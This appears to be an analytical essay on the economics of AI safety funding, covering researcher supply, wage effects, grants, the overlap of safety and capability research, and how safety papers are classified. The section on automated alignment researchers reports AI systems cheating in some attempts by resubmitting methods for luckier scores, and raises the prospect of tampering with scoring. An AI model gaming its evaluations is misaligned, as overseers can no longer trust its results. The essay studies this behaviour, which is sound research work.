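Some organisations can take in large sums. Besides the grant to Resolution, Coefficient gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that will let FAR.AI expand significantly. But it will take time to see what research these organisations produce at their new size.

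Some small projects do go unfunded. In a round that ended in July, grantmaking.ai, a programme at Manifund, received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them and the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. At the round's average grant of about $30,000, funding all 58 would cost less than $2 million, or about a thousandth of expected giving for the year. A funder could do useful work by supporting such projects and still not know how to spend the next billion dollars.

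Organisations that can manage tens of millions of dollars well may be scarcer than funding. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start new AI safety organisations, with funding of $20 million to more than $200 million for those that reach its largest stage. A funder that already had many strong organisations to choose from would have less reason to advertise for founders.

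Grantmakers are also scarce. Manifund's staff estimates for the thirteen funders total about 140 full-time workers, or about $13 million of expected giving per person. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named staff for its estimated $250 million. Having so few staff could slow decisions or lead funders to favour a few large recipients over many small ones.

Money can ease some of these shortages. BlueDot has made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. But new researchers need training and supervision, so a sudden rise in funding probably achieves less per dollar than the same rise spread over several years.

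### Doubling a budget and changing a share

A developer can double its safety budget while safety's share of its total spending falls. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Suppose a developer uses 6 per cent of its research compute for safety. If it triples its research compute but only doubles the amount used for safety, safety's share falls to 4 per cent.

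Raising safety's share of a fixed total takes resources from other research. Going from 6 to 12 per cent doubles the compute for safety and cuts the compute for everything else by about 6.4 per cent. That is a modest loss for capability research, although a company in a close race may not see it that way.

If charities doubled their expected 2026 giving, safety research would gain another $1.85 billion, but its ratio to the four companies' capital expenditure would rise only from 1:400 to 1:200. A regulator who fears that capability is advancing faster than safety has more reason to care about safety's share of spending than a funder trying to answer one alignment question. A promise to double a safety budget should satisfy the regulator only if total research spending less than doubles over the same period.

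### China

China is a difficult case for the idea that extra funding helps most where funding is scarcest. ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", and argues that the lack of funding holds the field back more than ideology does. Chinese graduates who worry about AI risk have few places to work on it beyond underfunded doctoral programmes and a handful of other posts.

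ChinaTalk cites a Forbes count of 539 Chinese billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion together. But Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to health and education. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership, which makes it safer for donors to support causes the state already approves of.

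Another 2016 law restricts foreign funding by requiring foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. The public-security authorities oversee the system. Many Chinese non-profits had received 80–90 per cent of their money from abroad. In the years after the law, according to research that ChinaTalk cites, they came to get 80–90 per cent from domestic sources.

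China has almost no independent money for safety research, which leaves most of the work to the state. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it also builds its own models. China's counterpart to the AI Security Institute began in 2025 as a network of people already employed elsewhere, without a separate budget or staff. Safety research does take place in China, but the shortage of independent money makes it harder for a researcher to spend years on a question that no ministry or company yet considers important.

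The value of an extra dollar of safety funding in China thus depends heavily on who provides it. ChinaTalk thinks that one or two committed Chinese billionaires could finance a sizeable safety field. A foreign foundation would first have to find a partner that the authorities accept, and ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would permit foreign funding on a large scale. The Astralis Foundation is trying to fund work on a smaller scale, with grants for safety research capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China.

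## Whether researchers change topic when funding changes

A grant for safety research leads to extra research only if somebody is available to do it, and most people who could do it already work on something else. A scientist considering a new topic has to weigh how useful her skills would be, how much credit a result would bring, what the work pays, which tools she would need and whether anyone would fund it. Even a generous grant may not persuade her to switch if she would spend its first two years learning what her competitors already know.

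### What it costs to move a scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2–3 million each for a narrow topic such as treating opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. If a scientist is equally likely to apply to a call close to her own work and to a more distant one that offers more money, the difference in money is the price of the extra distance.

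To measure distance, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. The method gives two documents, a and b, a similarity score:

Sim(a, b) = Σ λ(j,a) × λ(j,b) / f(j)

The sum runs over every topic j that a document might contain. Here f is how often the topic appears across all documents, and λ rises with how much a given document uses it. Two papers on the same rare virus score highly, while a shared mention of cells adds almost nothing to the score.

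Myers then examined about 20 million pairs of scientists and calls. On average, the chance that a given scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. He also estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect, because a larger pot of money attracts more applicants, which makes it worth less to each. In one version of the estimate, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised her chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000. One standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000, or 2.4 if he ignored the expected competition. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

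Overall, getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, which is only a small change, took about four times as much expected funding. That was an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an early draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

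*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) estimates that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change her work by 30 per cent. The grants in the data averaged about $1.9 million over their whole life. Because an applicant may not win, the grant itself has to be larger than the amount she expects, so at even odds it would have to be $8 million.

These figures may overstate how much a topic's distance from scientists' earlier work deters them. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funded, so scientists may already have disliked some of the topics.

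Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winning funding led applicants to publish more and to write papers closer to the call's topic, although both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted calls also seem to attract more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may more than make up for their extra cost.

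A funder of alignment research therefore faces a trade-off. The cheapest researchers to recruit already do work close to alignment, but their direction also changes least. For example, paying someone who studies deception in language models to study it slightly differently is easy and achieves little.

Switching topics is probably cheaper in AI than in biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A researcher who moves from capability research to alignment can keep using mostly the same software and chips. Outsiders can also run alignment experiments on models whose weights anyone can download, without paying to train one.

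Lower barriers seem to bring researchers into a field. Myers describes two studies by Azoulay and colleagues of what happened after scientists retracted papers or died unexpectedly. Scientists from neighbouring fields entered when fewer competitors or gatekeepers were in the way. A cheaper tool removes a different barrier, but it should help newcomers in a similar way.

The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. A long grant may therefore not be enough to get a young researcher without tenure to take on a risky alignment question.

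### When new money raises pay

A funder can also fail by paying more for the same researchers. Salaries make up most research spending, and the number of scientists changes slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American wage survey data to show that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in jobs related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of research funding's effect may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies that received no government money had to pay the higher wages too, so some private research disappeared.

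A short calculation gives the share of new money that becomes new work. Let σ be the elasticity of supply, the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1 per cent. To get 1 per cent more researchers, a field has to raise pay by 1/σ per cent. If everyone gets the rise, total spending goes up by 1 + 1/σ per cent. The share of a small funding increase that buys new work is therefore

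1 / (1 + 1/σ) = σ / (1 + σ)

and the rest goes on higher pay. For a large increase, with L the number of researchers and E total spending on them, the same reasoning gives

L₂ / L₁ = (E₂ / E₁)^(σ/(1+σ))

In a hypothetical example, a field employs 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each, and a funder adds $100 million to that $200 million total. If a 1% rise in pay increases the number of researchers by about 0.5% (σ = 0.5), the field ends up with 1,145 researchers earning $262,000 each. Only $29 million of the new money pays for additional researchers at the old rate, and the other $71 million goes to higher pay.

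| Elasticity of supply (σ) | Researchers after the gift | Pay | New work | Higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,145 | $262,000 | $29m | $71m |
| 1 | 1,225 | $245,000 | $45m | $55m |
| 2 | 1,310 | $229,000 | $62m | $38m |
| 5 | 1,402 | $214,000 | $80m | $20m |

Raises may stop researchers from leaving, and they give students a reason to train for the field, so σ is larger over ten years than over one. A small field can also recruit from much larger neighbouring fields, which the scientists Goolsbee studied could not do as a group. Safety research might therefore have a higher σ than American science as a whole, if switching costs are modest.

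### The supply of safety researchers

Safety groups compete for staff with frontier developers, which pay the most. Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research, states in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but that it will not match the equity that frontier developers give their staff. That equity could be worth a great deal if the company succeeds, so a nonprofit may be unable to compete on pay alone. It can still offer things that some researchers value more, such as the freedom to choose their own research questions.

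Developers might even want pay to be high. The paper *Defensive Hiring* argues that established companies sometimes recruit researchers partly to raise potential rivals' wage costs. The tactic works best when higher pay attracts few additional researchers and the company has a lot to protect. The evidence covers the American economy from 1929 to 2020 rather than AI, but both conditions plausibly hold for frontier developers.

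When an academic leaves for a company, the effect on safety research depends on her work before and after the move. If she moves from a university safety group to a company's safety team, the number of safety researchers stays the same, although she may get more computing power. The field may still have fewer researchers later, because her university has one fewer person to supervise students. Some funding helps researchers stay outside the companies. For example, OpenAI is giving $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

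Training newcomers addresses the shortage more directly. Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* that paying employers to hire more scientists works only if the supply of scientists grows in response. Fellowships and career-change grants increase that supply. BlueDot Impact's career grants average about $59,000, so $10 million would help about 170 people change careers.

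The people trained would still need jobs. Suppose training makes 10 per cent more people willing to work at any given salary in the invented field above, but the field's budget stays at $200 million. With σ at 0.5, the field would employ about 1,066 researchers and their pay would fall to about $188,000. Funding both training and hiring therefore works better than funding either alone.

It is much harder to measure how many people entered safety research in 2025 and 2026 than to measure funding. BlueDot's career grants are evidence that people are moving in, but the number of grants is not enough to tell how many recipients will stay. Charitable giving may more than triple between the two years. If charities were the only employers and σ were 1, a rise of that size would increase the number of researchers and their pay by about 80 per cent each. The number of researchers is unlikely to grow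 that much in one year, so much of the money will probably go to higher pay, computing power or reserves.

### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution is a useful test of how quickly a large grant can lead to research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that the organisation began in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, so the funder's process caused little delay.

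The grant has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for funding research elsewhere. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on hiring success and computing needs. This gives Coefficient some protection if Resolution cannot find enough good people. If a researcher cost $500,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), the base would pay for 72 people for three years, before any spending on computing power.

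How much this adds to safety research depends on where the recruits come from. Resolution is looking for theorists who want to move quickly and empirical researchers who want more rigour. Suppose it hires 40 people from other safety groups, ten from capability research and ten from outside AI. Safety research then gains 20 people, or more if the other groups fill their vacancies from outside the field. The 40 from other safety groups may still achieve more than before, because Resolution plans to put them in close-knit teams with plenty of computing power.

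Resolution expects to rely on AI systems as well as people. It argues that these systems can now make nontrivial progress on theory, and it intends to spend part of the grant on running them.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, a funder can buy more of it without waiting for people to retrain. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems can do this research on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the automated researchers ran on one of its models, Claude Opus 4.8.

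Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it and then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed, as a fraction. The final score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

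For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the automated researchers had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the automated methods, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

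An automated researcher still costs far less per hour than a human one. It costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five automated researchers running for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. These figures exclude the chips used for training and the work of choosing and checking the safety tests.

Human guidance did not help much either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the automated researchers choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets of runs performed similarly. For this type of problem, an experienced researcher's sense of what to try may no longer be what limits progress.

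In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the two models are equally safe in general.

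Chen and colleagues caught their automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these cases involved resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that the systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder to hide its cheating could tamper with the scoring.

Much of alignment research lacks tests like those that already existed for all ten failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important alignment tasks are too vague to supervise reliably. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned model.

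Somebody therefore has to design tests and judge work that no test covers, which limits how much automation can increase the existing workforce's output. If these tasks take a fifth of a researcher's time today, automating everything else would make her at most five times as productive. Demand for people who can do the remaining fifth would rise, and so would their pay.

Capability researchers can use the same kind of automation, and it may help them more. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment could take a long time. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

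## Where safety and capability knowledge overlap

Better solar panels take business away from coal plants because both produce electricity. Safety and capability rarely compete in this way, because customers buy both in a single AI system, and one training run often changes both. Developers may pay for some safety research on their own initiative, since an unsafe system is hard to sell. But a funder who pays for safety research may also advance capability.

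### When each technology needs the other

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a temporary subsidy is enough when the two inputs are close substitutes. When the elasticity of substitution ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, like a car's engine and its brakes. Users need both, so the less advanced input limits the whole product. The price of that input rises, and research on it becomes more profitable.

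In the earlier example, ε was 3, clean machines were half as good as dirty ones, and clean research earned about 40 per cent of what dirty research earned. If ε is 0.5 instead, clean research earns 26 per cent more than dirty research. If clean machines are also only a quarter as good as dirty ones, it earns 59 per cent more.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that when clean and dirty technologies are complements and clean technology starts out behind, scientists at first work only on clean technology and later on both. The share in clean research approaches ηd / (ηc + ηd), where ηc and ηd are the chances that a research attempt succeeds in clean and dirty research. If those chances are 10 per cent and 30 per cent, three quarters of scientists end up in clean research. The harder field gets more scientists, and both technologies improve at the same rate.

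If safety and capability were complements of this kind, safety would attract plenty of research without a subsidy. But for the formula to give safety the 6 per cent of research compute that Anthropic reported, a safety attempt would have to be about 16 times as likely to succeed as a capability attempt. Few people would call alignment the easier problem, so it is doubtful that the two are complements of this kind. The comparison is rough because the formula counts scientists, while Anthropic's figure measures compute.

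When safety and capability are complements, a safety subsidy also encourages capability research. Suppose a new safety technique lets hospitals trust AI agents with patient records. Capability then limits sales to hospitals, so developers have more reason to work on it. In the energy model, the 26 per cent advantage of clean research likewise disappears once clean machines catch up. Dirty production then keeps growing, and only an end to long-run growth prevents an environmental disaster.

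The balancing also depends on prices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy with a software sector and a device sector, in which AI agents may divert capacity from useful work. If AI improves in the device sector, software becomes relatively expensive, which gives a software agent more reason to do useful work. Higher wages weaken this effect, and it reverses if the two goods are too easy to substitute for each other. The effect also requires buyers to notice when something is missing, and they can notice that a program doesn't run but not that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something catastrophic.

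### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is probably the best-known safety technique that also made AI systems more useful. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. To change this, developers have the model write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the first model's weights so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

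People who compare a model's answers provide training data for both safety and capability. They help make the model safer when they prefer a refusal over instructions for making a weapon, and more competent when they prefer a working program over a broken one. The reward model combines these preferences into one score, so training for a higher score improves both.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, note that developers applied training on user preferences to summarising, answering questions and writing code. They argue that because users prefer smarter models, this training can amount to making models more intelligent in general. They would rather researchers model more lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship.

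The indirect effect on capability may have been even larger. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and sales help pay for the next, more capable model. A funder who supported the method only for its safety benefits could not have prevented this effect.

### Interpretability

The by-product of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is harder to predict. To detect when a model is lying, for example, researchers can record its internal activity while it answers truthfully and again while it follows an instruction to lie. They look for a pattern that appears only when the model lies, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's answers change. If the answers change, the researchers can build a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the pattern appears.

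Such a monitor adds almost nothing to what the model can do. But researchers could use the same steps to find out why a model makes mistakes in arithmetic, and a developer could use that finding to build a better model. So the by-product depends on what researchers look for and who uses the results, and it is largely unmeasured. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models on safety and capability but left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks (standard tests).

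### How large a by-product is too large?

Let k be the capability by-product, the units of capability progress that come with one unit of safety research. Whether a subsidy reduces risk depends on k and two other numbers. The first is d, the share of the newly funded researchers who leave capability research to take the money, which slows capability down. The second is h, the units of safety research needed to offset the danger from one unit of capability progress. If the subsidy pays for x units of safety research, the net gain is

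x − h(k − d)x

The first term is the new safety research, and the second is the part of it that extra capability uses up. The subsidy reduces risk as long as k is below d + 1/h.

The table shows a hypothetical subsidy that pays for 100 units of safety research. A quarter of the researchers come from capability research (d = 0.25), and each unit of capability needs two units of safety to offset it (h = 2).

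| By-product (k) | Change in capability | Safety research needed to offset it | Net gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | −50 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 75 | 150 | −50 |

The same subsidy is very useful at k = 0 but starts to do harm at k = 0.75. If all the researchers came from outside AI, the harm would start at k = 0.5. Recruiting from capability teams therefore allows a larger by-product before the subsidy does harm, unless the developers quickly replace the people who leave.

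Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a way to apply this idea without knowing h. They compare raising only an existing model's safety score with raising both its safety score and its general capability. They call the extra capability a "capabilities externality" and ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability. A researcher would measure a method's effect on its safety goal and on a general test, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. The most cautious researchers would aim for almost no effect on the general test.

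One example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection with little gain in accuracy. Safety research on at least some problems can therefore make progress while adding little to capabilities.

Ruling out any by-product would exclude some useful work, since the subsidy in the table still does good at k = 0.5. A related objection is that researchers can study some long-term safety problems only on more capable systems, so they need to advance capability themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems need no such advance, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger systems. Others have built much stronger systems since 2022, which supports the second part of that reply.

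### The Safetywashing study

Ren and his co-authors asked whether more capable models score higher on safety tests anyway. If they do, a developer can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

They first needed a single measure of capability, so they tested 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis found the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled results, using those weights. Among the examples they list, scores ranged from about 4.9 for Mixtral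 8x22B to −7.6 for a very small Qwen model.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer models, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low.

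| Safety area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Overseeing stronger AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Deliberately difficult text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
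| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The first two rows fit the account of human feedback. In Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and in MT-Bench, a language model judges answers in a way designed to match human preferences. Both often served as measures of alignment, yet MT-Bench correlated with capability more closely than the capability benchmarks did with each other. The computing power used in training also predicted the two scores (79.8 and 61.5 per cent).

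More capable models were better at recognising what people consider wrong, but they behaved less ethically in games that reward power-seeking and agreed more readily with a user's mistaken opinion. Human feedback may encourage this sycophancy, since people like agreement, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same (−65.6 per cent) among base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into chat assistants.

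The measured overlap between safety and capability sometimes depends on the metric. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. One measure of calibration, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation with accuracy of 20.1 per cent, while another common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent. The Brier score combines the calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

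Around half of the safety benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined largely measured capability. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, because scaling will probably solve the rest. They don't claim that scaling makes AI safer overall, since it also increases models' knowledge that is useful for weapons.

These correlations show that capability research raises some safety scores, but they don't estimate k, which measures how much capability comes out of safety research. A method could improve a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable, and a researcher could show this by testing the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that researchers would keep running such tests. They point out that early metrics for robustness to corrupted images controlled for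 capability, but later researchers drifted away from them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old, but newer studies find a similar pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other benchmarks for the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

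Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise a refusal score by making the model more cautious about everything. Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept they were supposed to measure did. Part of any correlation between safety and capability scores may therefore come from the format of the tests.

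The link between capability and good behaviour is weak in most of the newer studies. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the measured knowledge of up to 22 models with three outcomes. The correlation was +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With about twice as many models, the two safety figures changed to −0.16 and +0.34, so neither is reliable on its own. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour.

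*HearsayBench* (2026) tests how models handle human rights in realistic scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model from the same developer, but 0.09 lower on safety. For two similar steps between Google's Gemini models, capability rises by about 0.6 and safety by at most 0.11.

Evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. *SafeChain* (2025) finds that reasoning models in the DeepSeek-R1 family become safer as they get bigger. *SafeRBench* (2025) also finds that safety improves with size, but only up to a point, beyond which models can be so strongly inclined to help that they treat harmful requests as legitimate. In the biological-risk tests of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often have lower safety scores. Making a small model larger may help it recognise harmful requests,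 while making a large model larger may not make it more likely to refuse them.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who built them. They tested few models per developer, but the result suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability, which is necessary for steering to work.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

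Safety and capability also share inputs, above all computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* shows how cheaper computing power can either raise or lower safety. Each developer divides its computing power between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs):

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The number θ shows how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. If θ is negative, higher performance makes safety easier.

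If computing power gets cheaper and a developer doubles both Xp and Xs, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). The odds improve if α is larger than θβ and get worse if it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when identical developers compete and choose their own split between safety and performance.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling all its computing power reduces the chance to about 8.5 per cent. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 11.7 per cent. A general subsidy for chips would therefore reduce the risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

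The answer therefore depends on θ, which probably varies between problems. The benchmark results suggest that θ is low or negative for avoiding common misconceptions and high for keeping dangerous knowledge away from users. The effect of helping a single developer is uncertain for the same reason. Unless that developer is far more careful than its rivals, a subsidy often makes things worse, because the rivals cut corners to keep up. Jensen and his co-authors checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

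### Do companies pay for safety themselves?

An optimistic reply is that overlap helps, because a developer that earns money from safer systems will fund the research without a subsidy. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when this is true. In his analysis, one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, which use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes trouble, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for more safety training.

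Errors become rarer as safety data increases, following a power law. If the exponent is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of errors. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals, so competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it captures only part of the gain from its safety work. That work benefits every agency, but the provider has to bargain with each of them over fees, so it may spend too little. A minimum safety standard raises investment in the model, although a very strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

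Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. The optimistic reply is largely right about everyday errors, since businesses that suffer from errors will pay to reduce them. It doesn't extend to rare disasters that mostly harm people who are not customers.

This makes a funder's choice somewhat easier, because developers usually want research with a large by-product anyway, and crowding out is likely to be highest for such research.

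### The work this leaves unfunded

Hendrycks and Mazeika expect problems to be neglected when they are rare but severe, harm many people outside the market, or lie far in the future. Together with the benchmark results, this suggests that companies have little reason to pay for several kinds of work.

As models become more capable, they learn more that could help someone make a biological weapon. The benefit of removing this knowledge goes almost entirely to the public, since few customers will pay extra for a model that knows less biology.

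Research on rare misbehaviour, such as deception or blackmail, has a similar problem, because most customers will never see it. Such research includes interpretability aimed at monitoring and methods for finding hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Resistance to jailbreaks is a partial exception, because widely reported misuse embarrasses the developer.

The market may reward sycophancy. Many users like being agreed with, so a developer that trains its model to contradict them when they are wrong could lose customers to one that doesn't.

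Somebody also has to check whether safety tests measure what they are meant to. The computing is cheap. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $3,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Researchers' time costs far more. A developer also has little reason to pay for a better test that might make its model look less safe.

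## Counting research as safety or capability

Economists could measure the direction of research in energy and medicine because officials had already sorted most inventions. Patent examiners assign every patent to detailed technical classes, and the European Patent Office tags patents on technologies that limit climate change as Y02. A drug company has to name the condition its product treats before a regulator will approve it. Economists still have to choose which classes to call clean or which diseases to group together, but they start from records that others made for another purpose.

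AI has no agreed equivalent. Patent classes exist for machine learning and for computer security, so patents may be some help in counting AI security research. But no class separates methods that make a model safer from those that make it more capable, and alignment researchers mostly publish papers rather than file patents. The leading research repositories have no single category for AI safety, and there is no widely accepted standard for what belongs in one, according to *How we define AI safety tools* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

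### Sorting papers

A method for finding safety papers can miss some of them or include papers on other subjects. Recall is the share of all safety papers that the method finds. Precision is the share of the papers it labels as safety that really are about safety.

The simplest method is a keyword search. ETO's *New features* calls this brittle, because the searcher may leave out an important word and researchers change the words they use. A long list of keywords also picks up papers that aren't about safety. In the first of its two stages, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) labels a paper "AI safety & reliability" if its title or abstract contains any of 23 terms, including "control", "testing" and "evaluation". A paper on a cheaper way to train chatbots would get this label if its abstract mentioned an evaluation.

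Grouping papers by citation depends less on their vocabulary. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* used groups of papers linked by citation to trace how the field had developed. But it is hard to tell a paper's purpose from its citations. Researchers who study how to fool image-recognition systems cite the people who build them, so papers by both may end up in the same group.

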